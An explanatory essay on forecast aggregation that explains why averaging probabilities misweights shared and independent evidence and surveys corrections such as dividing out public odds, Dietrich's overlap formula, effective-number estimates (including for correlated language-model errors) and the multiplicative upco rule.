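# How averaging probabilities misweights shared and independent evidence

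## What an average does to shared and private evidence

Opinion pooling, or forecast aggregation, combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one. It comes up wherever a decision rests on more than one opinion. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the examples of a climate panel reporting to a government and a jury settling the facts of a case. The usual method is some kind of average. Central banks combine inflation forecasts with a mean or a median, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes both for its survey of professional forecasters (Satopää, 2017, *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*).

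An average of probabilities depends only on the probabilities, not on the evidence behind them. Ten people who read the same newspaper article have one article's worth of evidence between them, while ten people who each made their own observation have ten observations. Both groups could give the same ten probabilities and so get the same average, even though the second group knows a good deal more.

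### Odds, log odds and likelihood ratios

A person's credence in a claim is the probability he or she gives it. The odds are that probability divided by the probability that the claim is false, so a credence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4, and 50% is odds of 1. The prior is the credence a person starts from, before the evidence in question arrives. Odds are handy because they reduce Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to one multiplication:

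new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive test multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 999 by ten, which makes them 10 to 999, or a probability of about 1%.

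Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The positive test adds the logarithm of 10 to any starting log odds, which is why Neyman treats log odds as units of evidence. Evidence against a claim has a likelihood ratio below 1, so the logarithm is negative.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence is correct only if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one piece doesn't help predict the other. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, imagines two jurors who each notice something in the defendant's behaviour that points to guilt. Both observations are more likely if the defendant is guilty, so learning of one should raise anyone's expectation of the other. Multiplying is still correct despite this correlation, but not if the observations have some further connection, for instance if a sleepless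 night made the defendant look shifty to both jurors. "Independent evidence" is short for evidence with no such further connection.

Two forecasters who start from 50% and each forecast 80% have gone from odds of 1 to odds of 4, so each has seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If they read the same report, that ratio applies only once, and someone with all their evidence would also be at 4 to 1, or 80%. If their evidence is independent, both ratios apply, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the right figure is 94%.

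The average is 80% in both cases. The median, the geometric mean and every weighted mean are also 80%, because the two numbers being averaged are equal. Satopää gives the example of two doctors, one who reads a patient's MRI scan and one who reads the blood test. Each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Anyone who saw both results would be more confident than that, but all of these averages would still be 90%.

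The starting point matters as well as the overlap. Dietrich considers a group whose members all give a claim 70% on private evidence. If they began at 50%, the group figure should be above 70%. If they began higher than 70%, then every one of them has seen evidence against the claim, and the group figure should be below 70%. For n forecasters with a common prior (they would all agree if they had the same evidence) and independent private evidence, the exact rule is

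combined odds = (product of the n reported odds) ÷ (prior odds)ⁿ⁻¹

*Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004), an earlier version of the argument, explains the division. Each report already includes the prior, so multiplying n reports counts the prior n times, and dividing by it n − 1 times leaves it counted once. For the two forecasters at 80%, the combined figure is 98% if the prior is 20%, 94% if it is 50%, 80% if it is 80%, and 64% if it is 90%.

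This correction has no effect when the experts start from 50%, because it divides by odds of 1. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, work through a case where it matters. Two experts start from 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and each arrive at odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, which counts the prior odds twice. Dividing by 4 gives the correct figure of 16 to 1.

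### The weight each piece of evidence gets

In the two-forecaster example, the average is either right or not extreme enough. Uneven sharing can also move the average towards a side that the combined evidence doesn't favour. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%. Two read the same report, which favours the claim 4 to 1, and the third reads an independent report, which counts 4 to 1 against it. Their credences are then 80%, 80% and 20%. Someone who had read both reports would multiply 4 by 1/4, get odds of 1, and return to 50%. The arithmetic mean is 60%. The reports are equally strong, so the mean is above 50% only because more forecasters read the favourable one.

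The size of this effect follows from writing the forecasters' positions in log odds. Call the common prior log odds L₀, and suppose the group's evidence consists of independent pieces, where piece j adds an amount eⱼ to the log odds of anyone who holds it. Each forecaster's log odds are then L₀ plus the amounts for the pieces that he or she holds. Add up all n forecasters and divide by n. The prior occurs in every term and comes through whole. A piece held by k forecasters occurs in k of the n terms and comes through as k/n of itself:

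average log odds = L₀ + sum of (kⱼ/n) × eⱼ

log odds on all the evidence = L₀ + sum of eⱼ

Averaging log odds gives evidence held by k of n forecasters a weight of k/n, although every piece should get weight 1. Neyman derives the case where each forecaster holds one private piece. The average then matches the log odds of an imaginary expert whose evidence has the average strength of the forecasters' evidence, but those strengths should be added.

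For the three forecasters, the favourable report gets weight 2/3 and the unfavourable one 1/3:

| Method | Weight of the favourable report (two readers) | Weight of the unfavourable report (one reader) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report counted once | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Averaging log odds | 2/3 | 1/3 | 61% |
| Averaging probabilities | roughly 2/3 | roughly 1/3 | 60% |
| Multiplying odds | 2 | 1 | 80% |

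The k/n rule is exact for averaged log odds and only approximate for averaged probabilities. Near 50%, changes in probability and log odds are almost proportional, so averaging either gives nearly the same result. Far from 50%, they are no longer proportional. If one forecaster has evidence that takes her from 50% to 99.9%, and a second has none and stays at 50%, averaging their log odds gives 97%, so the first forecaster's evidence gets a weight of one half, as the rule predicts. Averaging their probabilities gives 75%, which amounts to a weight of less than one sixth on the log-odds scale.

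For some estimates of quantities, such as a company's earnings, the pieces of evidence add up directly in the units of the estimate, and the rule is exact for the ordinary mean. Satopää gives an example with three forecasters and five pieces of information. The mean gives full weight to the one piece that all three hold and too little to the other four.

### The sense in which an average double-counts

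An average gives evidence held by k of n forecasters k/n of its full weight. That fraction never exceeds 1, so an average doesn't double-count shared evidence, although people often say it does, and evidence that everyone holds gets the correct weight. The error is in the relative weights. In the three-forecaster case, one report gets twice the weight of another of equal strength. *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast of Earnings* (Kim, Lim and Shaw, 2001) correctly states that the mean gives too much weight to analysts' common information relative to their private information.

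Satopää shows that a pooled estimate can be more accurate when it counts shared evidence more than once. Suppose two experts estimate a quantity that is the sum of three independent parts, all equally variable. Each expert knows one part privately, and both know the third. The mean gives the shared part a weight of 1 and each private part a weight of 1/2. By Satopää's formula, the best fixed weight on each expert is 2/3, which gives the shared part a weight of 4/3 and each private part a weight of 2/3. The expected squared distance from the full-information estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3, in units of one part's variance. The weight on an expert's estimate applies to both its shared and private parts, so raising the weight on the private parts above 1/2 also overcounts the shared part.

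Multiplying odds, by contrast, literally double-counts shared evidence, because a piece held by k people gets weight k. Multiplying the three forecasters' odds gives 80%, as if there had been two favourable reports. If fifty people read the same 4-to-1 report, multiplying their odds turns that one report into odds of about 10³⁰ to 1.

Averaging log odds is exactly right when everyone holds all the evidence, and multiplying the odds (with the prior divided out) is right when nobody's private evidence overlaps with anybody else's. Satopää illustrates the first case with the 787 people who guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair in Plymouth in 1906. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. They had all looked at the same ox, and their differences were presumably mostly errors of judgement, which averaging cancels well.

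*Neutral Pivoting* (2024) points out that the bias from shared information persists however many judges there are, and the k/n rule explains why. If two thirds of a crowd read the favourable report and one third read the other, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 whether the crowd has three people or three thousand. Evidence that only one person holds has a weight of 1/n, so it counts for less as the crowd grows.

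Pushing an average further from its starting point is a common remedy when it is too close to that point, but it doesn't always work. In the three-forecaster case, the average is already on the wrong side of 50%, so pushing it further makes it worse. Fixing it requires finding out which evidence each forecaster read and correcting for the overlap.

### Identical reports from different evidence

No formula that takes only the reported probabilities can be right in every case. For the two forecasters at 80%, the correct number is 80% if they share the same evidence and 94% if their evidence is independent, but the formula has to return the same number in both cases.

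Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give a version with coins in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A forecaster who sees this should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, their combined probability should also be 2/3. If they saw two separate flips of the coin, both heads, it should be 4/5.

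Even knowing that the forecasters saw different evidence may not be enough to determine how to combine their forecasts. In a very similar example from Neyman, the coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and two experts forecast whether tomorrow's flip will be heads. Each has seen one flip land heads, so each says 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the right combined forecast is 3/4. Multiplying their odds would give 4/5, which is too high. The two flips are independent given the coin's bias, but they are still related through the bias when only tomorrow's result is given.

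An extreme version of a second example from Satopää and colleagues has four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, and the event happens only in A and D. One forecaster learns whether the situation is one of A and B. The other learns whether it is one of A and C. Each always reports 50%, as would two people with no evidence, yet together they know for certain whether the event will happen.

Several theorists have studied what a pooling rule can guarantee in the worst case. They usually measure this by regret, the expected squared difference between the pooled probability and the one that a person with all the evidence would give. Chen and colleagues report that if the evidence may overlap in any way, the lowest regret any rule can guarantee is 1/4, which is achieved by always giving 50% regardless of the reports. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*,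 also find that no rule has a nontrivial guarantee in full generality, but they obtain one by restricting how the experts' information can fit together.

The difficulty arises even in ordinary cases. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes n forecasters who each estimate the sum of n + 1 independent quantities. Each forecaster sees one quantity privately, and all of them see the last. For large n, no function of their estimates is guaranteed to do appreciably better than ignoring them. Adding up the estimates counts the shared quantity n times, which obscures the private quantities, even though they make up nearly all of the true sum.

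These are worst-case results, and a rule that does badly in the worst case can still do well on ordinary questions. Assumptions about how the evidence overlaps can also greatly reduce the worst-case regret. For two forecasters with conditionally independent evidence and an unknown prior, Chen and colleagues reduce it to 0.0255 by multiplying each forecaster's log odds by 0.585 and adding the results, compared with 0.0625 for simple averaging.

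Knowing that forecasters have independent evidence is not enough to combine many forecasts well if their prior is unknown. *Robust forecast aggregation* (2018) proves that, in the limit of many forecasters, no scheme then does better than a forecast of 50%. Dietrich's rule suggests why, since it requires another division by the unknown prior odds for each additional forecaster. If ten forecasters with independent evidence all report 80%, the combined forecast should be odds of about a million to one if their prior was 50%, a probability of 80% if it was 80%, and about 0.3% if it was 90%.

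## Tracing which evidence is shared and correcting for it

A combiner who wants to distinguish two forecasters who read the same report from two who read separate reports needs to know more than their probabilities. Bayes' rule gives a way to use that extra knowledge. The combiner treats the forecasts as data and asks how likely they would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false:

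new odds = combiner's prior odds × P(these forecasts if the claim is true) ÷ P(these forecasts if it is false)

This is supra-Bayesian pooling, which Dietrich traces to a 1974 paper by Peter Morris. Suppose the combiner starts at 50% and has a record of how two forecasters did on 100 true claims and 100 false ones. Both said 80% for 64 of the true claims and 4 of the false ones, a ratio of 16 to 1, so when they both say 80% again, the combined figure is 94%. If they had instead both said 80% for 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, the ratio would be 4 to 1 and the combined figure 80%. Each forecaster could be perfectly calibrated in either record, meaning that 80% of the claims they put at 80% are true, because the records can differ only in how often the two are right or wrong about the same claims.

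Theorists judge other pooling rules by this one because it is Bayes' rule, and several simpler rules follow from it under particular assumptions. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, shows that someone who consults a single calibrated expert about an unknown quantity should multiply their own prior by the expert's probability distribution and rescale. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a product formula for experts whose opinions are conditionally independent. They also derive a weighted average of the experts' probabilities and the combiner's prior, which applies when the combiner has specified only the average forecasts to expect and wants a formula that meets a certain consistency condition.

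Finding the likelihoods is the hard part. Few groups have a record of 200 similar questions, and Dietrich objects that agreeing on the likelihoods could be a harder pooling problem than the original one. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, makes the calculation manageable by assuming normal distributions, but whoever combines the forecasts still has to specify how dependent the sources are. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, notes that the number of quantities needed to describe how the experts are connected roughly doubles with each added expert. Ten forecasters can form 1,023 different groups, any of which could be exactly the people who hold a given piece of evidence.

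### Dividing out what everyone knows

In one common case, the combiner can skip the likelihoods. Suppose the forecasters have a common prior, some evidence that all of them hold, and independent private evidence. The public odds are the odds that the prior and the common evidence support on their own. Every report already includes them, so they take the place of the prior odds in the earlier rule for forecasters with only private evidence:

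correct odds = (product of the n reported odds) ÷ (public odds)ⁿ⁻¹

Nobody has to describe any private evidence for this to work. If the two forecasters who went from 50% to 80% have common evidence worth 2 to 1, the public odds are 2, and the correct odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 2 = 8, or 89%. Other values of the common evidence give other answers:

| Public odds | Each forecaster's private evidence | Correct odds | Probability |
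|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 in favour | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | 2 to 1 in favour | 8 | 89% |
| 4 | none | 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 2 to 1 against | 2 | 67% |

A rough guess at the public odds is good enough for many purposes with two forecasters, but not with ten. If all ten say 80%, public odds of 3.5 (a probability of 78%) lead to a combined probability of 93%, while public odds of 4.5 (82%) lead to 58%. Few people could say whether the common evidence supports 78% or 82%.

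The forecasters may also disagree about what the common evidence shows. Dietrich therefore asks each of them for two probabilities, one based on the common evidence alone and one based on all their evidence. These give each forecaster's public odds and final odds. Dividing the final odds by the public odds gives the likelihood ratio of the forecaster's private evidence. The combiner multiplies all the private ratios by an average of the public odds. Suppose one forecaster's odds go from 4 to 8 and another's from 1 to 3. Their private ratios are 2 and 3, the geometric mean of their public odds is 2, and the combined odds are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or 92%. Dietrich argues that an equally weighted average is reasonable for the public odds because the forecasters have the same information at that stage and differ only in how they interpret it.

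This method accepts each person's judgment of how strong their private evidence is, so someone who treats a weak clue as 20-to-1 evidence multiplies the group's odds by 20.

### Evidence that only some forecasters hold

The public-odds formula fails if some evidence is known to several forecasters but not to all of them. Dietrich gives the example of three jurors who have all read the charge. Juror 1 has also heard the first witness and noticed that the defendant was nervous. Juror 2 has heard the second witness and seen the defendant smile. Juror 3 has heard both witnesses and had a private chat with the defendant. With some made-up likelihood ratios for guilt, and a charge that leaves the odds at 1, the evidence looks like this:

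| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First witness | 3 | yes | | yes |
| Second witness | 2 | | yes | yes |
| Nervousness | 2 | yes | | |
| Smile | 2 | | yes | |
| Private chat | 1/2 | | | yes |

The jurors' odds are 6, 4 and 3. Counting each item of evidence once gives odds of 12, or a probability of 92%. Multiplying the jurors' odds together counts both witnesses twice and gives 72, or 99%. The public-odds formula doesn't correct this, because the public odds are 1.

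Dietrich's solution is to ask for the odds that each overlapping group would give on the evidence its members share. Jurors 1 and 3 share the charge and the first witness, so their shared odds are 3. Jurors 2 and 3 share the charge and the second witness, which makes 2. The correct odds are then

(juror 1 × juror 2 × juror 3) ÷ (shared by 1 and 3 × shared by 2 and 3) = 72 ÷ 6 = 12

In log odds, the general rule for three people is to add the three individual figures, subtract the figure for what each pair shares, and add back the figure for what all three share. Without the last step, evidence held by all three would not count, because it is added three times and then subtracted three times, once with each pair. Here jurors 1 and 2 share only what all three share, so those two terms cancel and leave the formula above. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternately adding and subtracting,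 and Dietrich gives an algorithm that works through the overlaps from the largest subgroup down.

Removing the partial overlaps is often easier. If someone tells juror 1 about the second witness and juror 2 about the first, both witnesses become common evidence. The public odds rise to 6, the jurors' own odds become 12, 12 and 3, and the public-odds formula gives 12 × 12 × 3 ÷ 6² = 12 again.

### When only the amount of overlap is known

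Weatherson works out a case in which the combiner knows how much evidence two experts share, but not which part of it. An urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles. Someone secretly marks one, and the claim is that the marked marble is white. She puts the marked marble in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to the first expert. Any of the ten could be the marked one, so the expert's credence is the proportion of white marbles in the jar. She then swaps some of the nine unmarked marbles for a fresh draw from the urn and shows the jar to the second expert. The experts have the same evidence if she swaps none, and conditionally independent evidence if she swaps all nine, in which case multiplying their odds is correct.

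Between those extremes there is no neat formula, so Weatherson computes the answers. For any given pair of reports, the correct credence moves away from 50% by nearly the same amount with each extra marble swapped. A simple mixture is therefore a good approximation, where k is the independent share of the evidence:

combined probability ≈ (1 − k) × (probability from the geometric mean of the odds) + k × (probability from the product of the odds)

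For two experts at 80% who share half their evidence, this gives 87%, halfway between 80% and 94%. The exact answer was 89% when the shared evidence was worth 2 to 1, which is also half of each expert's evidence measured in log odds.

We can learn something about the overlap from the experts' reports. If only one marble changes, their credences can't differ by more than ten percentage points. A wide gap between two people who interpret evidence in the same way means they have seen a good deal of different evidence.

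The approximation assumes a 50% prior and two equally informed experts. Weatherson also considers a case where one expert sees a jar of twenty marbles and the other sees only ten of them. The combiner doesn't know which expert saw more. If they report 60% and 80%, the right figure is almost exactly 80%, well above their average, because the less informed expert adds no evidence and the more extreme credence probably belongs to the one who saw more.

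### Asking how much evidence is behind each number

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) recommends an "evidence-first" method, in which people combine their evidence before computing a probability. The method builds on *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987). In the paper's main example, two members of a hiring committee estimate the chance that a television developer's next show will succeed. Ahmed says 70% and Beatrice says 30%. Each knows of eight of the developer's shows, with six successes among Ahmed's and two among Beatrice's. When they compare lists, they find that two of the failures are on both.

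So the committee knows of 14 different shows, with eight successes and six failures. Both members started from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely and is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. Adding that success and failure once gives the committee a probability of 9/16, or 56%. The average of 70% and 30% is 50%, which is too low because it counts the two shared failures twice.

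Counts also show how much new evidence should change a group's estimate. If the committee watches three more of the developer's shows and they all fail, its estimate drops from 56% to 47%. With twice as much evidence behind the original 56%, the estimate would drop only to 51%.

Adding up cases can give very different results from multiplying odds. Babic and colleagues describe two people who each estimate a 10% chance of success from about 1,000 separate trials. Together they have about 2,000 trials with a success rate of 10%, so the combined estimate is still 10%. Multiplying their odds would give about 1%. As with the coin of unknown bias, the trials are related through the success rate. Multiplying odds is for evidence about the particular case, such as a witness to this crime or a scan of this patient. A forecaster whose 10% is mostly a base rate from past cases should add up cases instead.

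When the forecasters can't list their cases, the same model still gives limits for the group figure. Suppose two people both say 80%, with equal amounts of evidence and very little influence from the prior. The group figure could be as low as 67% if they saw the same successes but different failures, and as high as 89% if they saw the same failures but different successes. For example, if each knows of the same eight successes and two different failures, the total is eight successes and four failures, or 67%.

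### Finding the overlap in practice

The simplest way to trace shared evidence is to have each forecaster list the documents, data, conversations and past cases behind their probability. The combiner can then make a table like the one for the jurors. Items that look different may still be the same evidence, as when two news stories rest on one press release. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model experts who each form an estimate from a set of cues, such as medical tests or past stock prices. They find that correlation between the cues is central to how closely the experts agree.

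The list should also cover methods and other people's forecasts. Broomell and Budescu quote Winkler on experts who share training, data and statistical tools, and Morris on experts who read one another's reports and discuss their views openly. A forecaster who moved from 60% to 70% after seeing a colleague's estimate has taken in some of the colleague's evidence without knowing what it was.

Next, the combiner asks each person what probability they would give based on the common sources alone. The group can discuss this openly, as Dietrich suggests, since everyone has the same material, but the final probabilities should stay separate. Asking works best before people look at their private evidence, because it is hard for them to set aside what they already know. Forecasters' guesses about one another's answers can also help estimate the overlap.

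If the forecasters can't say where their numbers come from, their past errors give some indication. Suppose n forecasters make unbiased estimates of a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two of them have error correlation r. The variance of their average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. An average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters, a result from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*:

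effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Correlations at the high end of this range occur in practice. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) estimate r in the Philadelphia Fed's survey of about 40 economists at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At r = 0.8, 40 economists are worth 1.24 independent ones, and five are worth 1.19. To estimate r, they divide the average covariance between pairs of forecasters' errors by the average variance of the errors. They prove that this estimate gives the correct average performance for groups of every size, even if some pairs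 are much more correlated than others.

The effective number describes how precise an average is. It doesn't show which people share which evidence, and a low r doesn't prove that their evidence differs. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was only 0.60. People can weigh the same facts differently and make random mistakes, and both lower the correlation without adding evidence.

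For yes-or-no questions, error correlations can also mislead in the other direction, making independent evidence look shared. Error is usually measured as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome scored as 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and always end at either 80% or 20%, using independent evidence. Their errors have a correlation of 0.64, because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. A better method is to correlate their forecasts separately among the events that happened and among those that didn't. For these two forecasters, both correlations would be zero.

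### Language models that make the same mistakes

Asking several AI language models the same question is an easy way to get many forecasts, but the models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rate is sometimes mistaken for an error correlation, but each question had three wrong answers, so models guessing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Using that third as r would make ten independent models count as 2.5. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

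Kim and colleagues do report actual correlations for a third task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They measured each model's error as its rating minus a human's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, all 20 models together would be worth 1.5 independent ones. That estimate is probably too low, because any mistake in the human rating enters every model's error and inflates the correlation.

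*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and concludes that the three are in effect one noisy forecaster. A correlation of 0.77 does make three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. But if these errors are forecasts minus outcomes, part of the correlation comes from the outcomes, and would be there even if the models had independent evidence. The paper contrasts its result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which is fair only if the questions were about equally hard. On questions easy enough that two forecasters with independent evidence always say 95% or 5%, their error correlation would be just 0.19.

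Agreement on wrong answers is harder to explain away, because two models that are both wrong have several wrong answers to choose from, although one may be especially tempting. Kim and colleagues found more of this agreement between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the two. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent forecasts.

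Mixing models can still help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looks for the best way to allocate a fixed number of forecasts per question among models. With five forecasts, the best allocation used four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model that had extra training. The last two models' predictions differed most from those of the other leading models.

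## Updating on independently informed experts who agree

Someone who is 60% confident in a claim learns that a colleague, with evidence of her own, is 80% confident. *Updating on the Credences of Others*, by Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), proposes a simple rule for such cases called upco, after the paper's title. A person with credence p who learns that someone else has credence q moves to

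new probability = pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This multiplies the two people's odds. Credences of 60% and 80% are odds of 1.5 and 4, which multiply to odds of 6, a credence of about 86%. Upco is therefore multiplicative pooling without a correction for the prior. Easwaran and colleagues trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on testimony. They offer it as a shortcut for people who can't do the full Bayesian calculation, which requires an opinion in advance about every credence the other person might report.

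### Deriving the rule

Suppose Ann's credence is p and she learns that Bob's is q. As in supra-Bayesian pooling, she treats the report as data and applies Bayes' rule:

Ann's new odds = Ann's odds × P(Bob reports q if the claim is true) ÷ P(Bob reports q if it is false)

This becomes upco if the ratio of the two probabilities equals Bob's own odds, q/(1 − q). Easwaran and colleagues get that ratio by assuming that the probability of Bob reporting q is proportional to q if the claim is true and to 1 − q if it is false. For instance, if Bob rounds to the nearest 10%, he might report 90% with probability 9/55 if the claim is true and 1/55 if it is false. Only the ratio matters, so Bob could be very cautious and nearly always report something close to 50%, as long as his rare reports of 90% are nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

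We can also get the ratio from three assumptions about Bob's evidence:

- Bob started at 50%.
- He judged the strength of his evidence correctly, so if he moved to 80%, its likelihood ratio was 4.
- His evidence is independent of Ann's, so the ratio is still 4 for someone who knows what she knows.

Bob's odds then equal the likelihood ratio of his evidence, and Ann reaches the same probability she would have if she had seen that evidence herself.

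Bob's 50% prior is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the formula. If his prior were different, Ann would also have to divide by his prior odds, as in the earlier rule for forecasters with a common prior.

Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. One friend has seen a good forecast and is 90% confident of sun, and another reports 70%. Uncorrected upco raises the first friend's probability to 95%. But the second friend also started at 80%, so her report of 70% means she has seen some sign of bad weather. Dividing the combined odds by the prior odds of 4 instead lowers the first friend's probability from 90% to 84%.

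The same correction works for bias. If a basketball fan says 60% before every game when he has no particular evidence, his starting point should be 60%. If Bob has all of Ann's evidence and some more, his starting point is Ann's current credence. Her odds then cancel, so she adopts his credence.

### Agreement as evidence

Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when the new credence is outside the range of the original ones, as when 60% and 80% become 86%. Averaging can't produce synergy. They take an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor who is 97% confident in a drug dose asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5% even though the colleague agrees, while Upco raises it to 99.9%.

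What matters is which side of the starting point a report is on, not whether it is higher or lower than the listener's own credence. With a starting point of 50%:

| Ann | Bob | Average | Upco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 40% | 90% | 65% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 30% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

A report of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, so multiplying Ann's odds by it changes nothing. Bob's credence is what it would be with no evidence, so Ann has nothing to learn from him, but averaging still moves her from 30% to 40%. The two methods agree when the credences are equally far from 50% on opposite sides. Easwaran and colleagues think that philosophers' heavy use of such symmetric examples has misled people into favouring averages.

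### Votes

Upco also fits the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 result that a majority vote of independent jurors, each more likely to be right than wrong, is more reliable than any one of them. If every juror is right 80% of the time, we can treat a guilty vote as a report of 80% and an innocent vote as a report of 20%. Each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 and each innocent vote divides them by 4, so only the margin counts. A vote of 10 to 0 for guilt gives odds of about a million to one, and so does a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Averaging the reports would give 80% for the first vote and 50.1% for the second.

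Many people find the close vote much less convincing than the unanimous one. Easwaran and colleagues reply, correctly, that the two votes are equally strong evidence if the jurors are independent. But if 2,010 independent jurors were each right 80% of the time, about 1,600 of them should agree. A nearly even split is overwhelming evidence that the jurors are less reliable than that or are not independent.

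### The order of consultation

Suppose someone at 30% meets a person at 50% and then one at 80%, and each time averages her probability with theirs. She goes to 40% and then 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she goes to 55% and then 52.5%. With upco, she ends at 63% either way, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

For a single claim, she could fix the average by keeping count of how many people she has consulted. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider reports about different but related claims. In their example, candidates X and Y are running for different seats. A reader puts 30% on both winning, 10% on X alone, 20% on Y alone and 40% on neither, for a total of 40% on X. One columnist gives X 80%, and another gives Y 60%. After each column, she combines the columnist's number with hers and then adjusts her other probabilities to fit. She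 leaves her conditional probabilities as they were, such as the probability that Y wins if X does. This adjustment is called Jeffrey conditionalization, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

With upco, she ends at 76% for X and 72% for Y, whichever column she reads first. With averaging, she ends at 59% for Y if she reads the column about X first and 63% if she reads the column about Y first.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant here, among rules that take just the two credences and meet four conditions:

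- Two credences of 50% combine to 50%.
- If one person is at 50%, a higher credence from the other gives a higher result.
- The result doesn't jump suddenly as the credences change.
- Swapping the two people's credences makes no difference.

Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic averages all meet these conditions, but with each of them the order can matter.

Upco with a correction for some other fixed prior also makes the order irrelevant, and it fails only one of the four conditions, the one about two credences of 50%. The theorem is therefore a good argument for multiplying odds, but it gives no reason to think that people start from 50%. Getting the same answer in either order also doesn't make that answer right. If both columnists relied on the same poll, upco counts the poll twice whichever column comes first. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that upco is always best, and they note that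 order should sometimes matter, for example if a pundit is insulted at being asked second and gives wild answers.

### Events that depend on an unknown chance

Upco overshoots in the earlier example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every value equally likely. If two people each see a different toss land heads, each gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. Upco combines their estimates into 80%, but the correct probability is 75%.

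The solution is to combine their opinions about the bias instead of their opinions about the next toss. For more than two possibilities, upco multiplies the people's credences in each possibility and rescales the results to add up to 1. Call the coin's chance of heads b. After seeing one head, each person's probability density for b is proportional to b, because a coin with twice the chance of heads was twice as likely to produce what they saw. The product is proportional to b², and rescaling makes it 3b². The probability of heads on the next toss is the average value of b under this density:

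∫ b × 3b² db from 0 to 1 = 3/4

Dietrich's theorem on group belief explains why this works. It applies to any set of competing hypotheses if the evidence is independent given each one, as the two observed tosses are given the bias. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Dietrich's result shows that, for opinions about objective chance, upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If some biases were more probable than others at the start, we also have to divide by the shared prior at each value of b.

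This method needs more than one number from each person, because a report of 2/3 could come from one toss or from a long record. With long records, the combined figure should stay close to 2/3, as in the earlier example of two people with 1,000 trials each.

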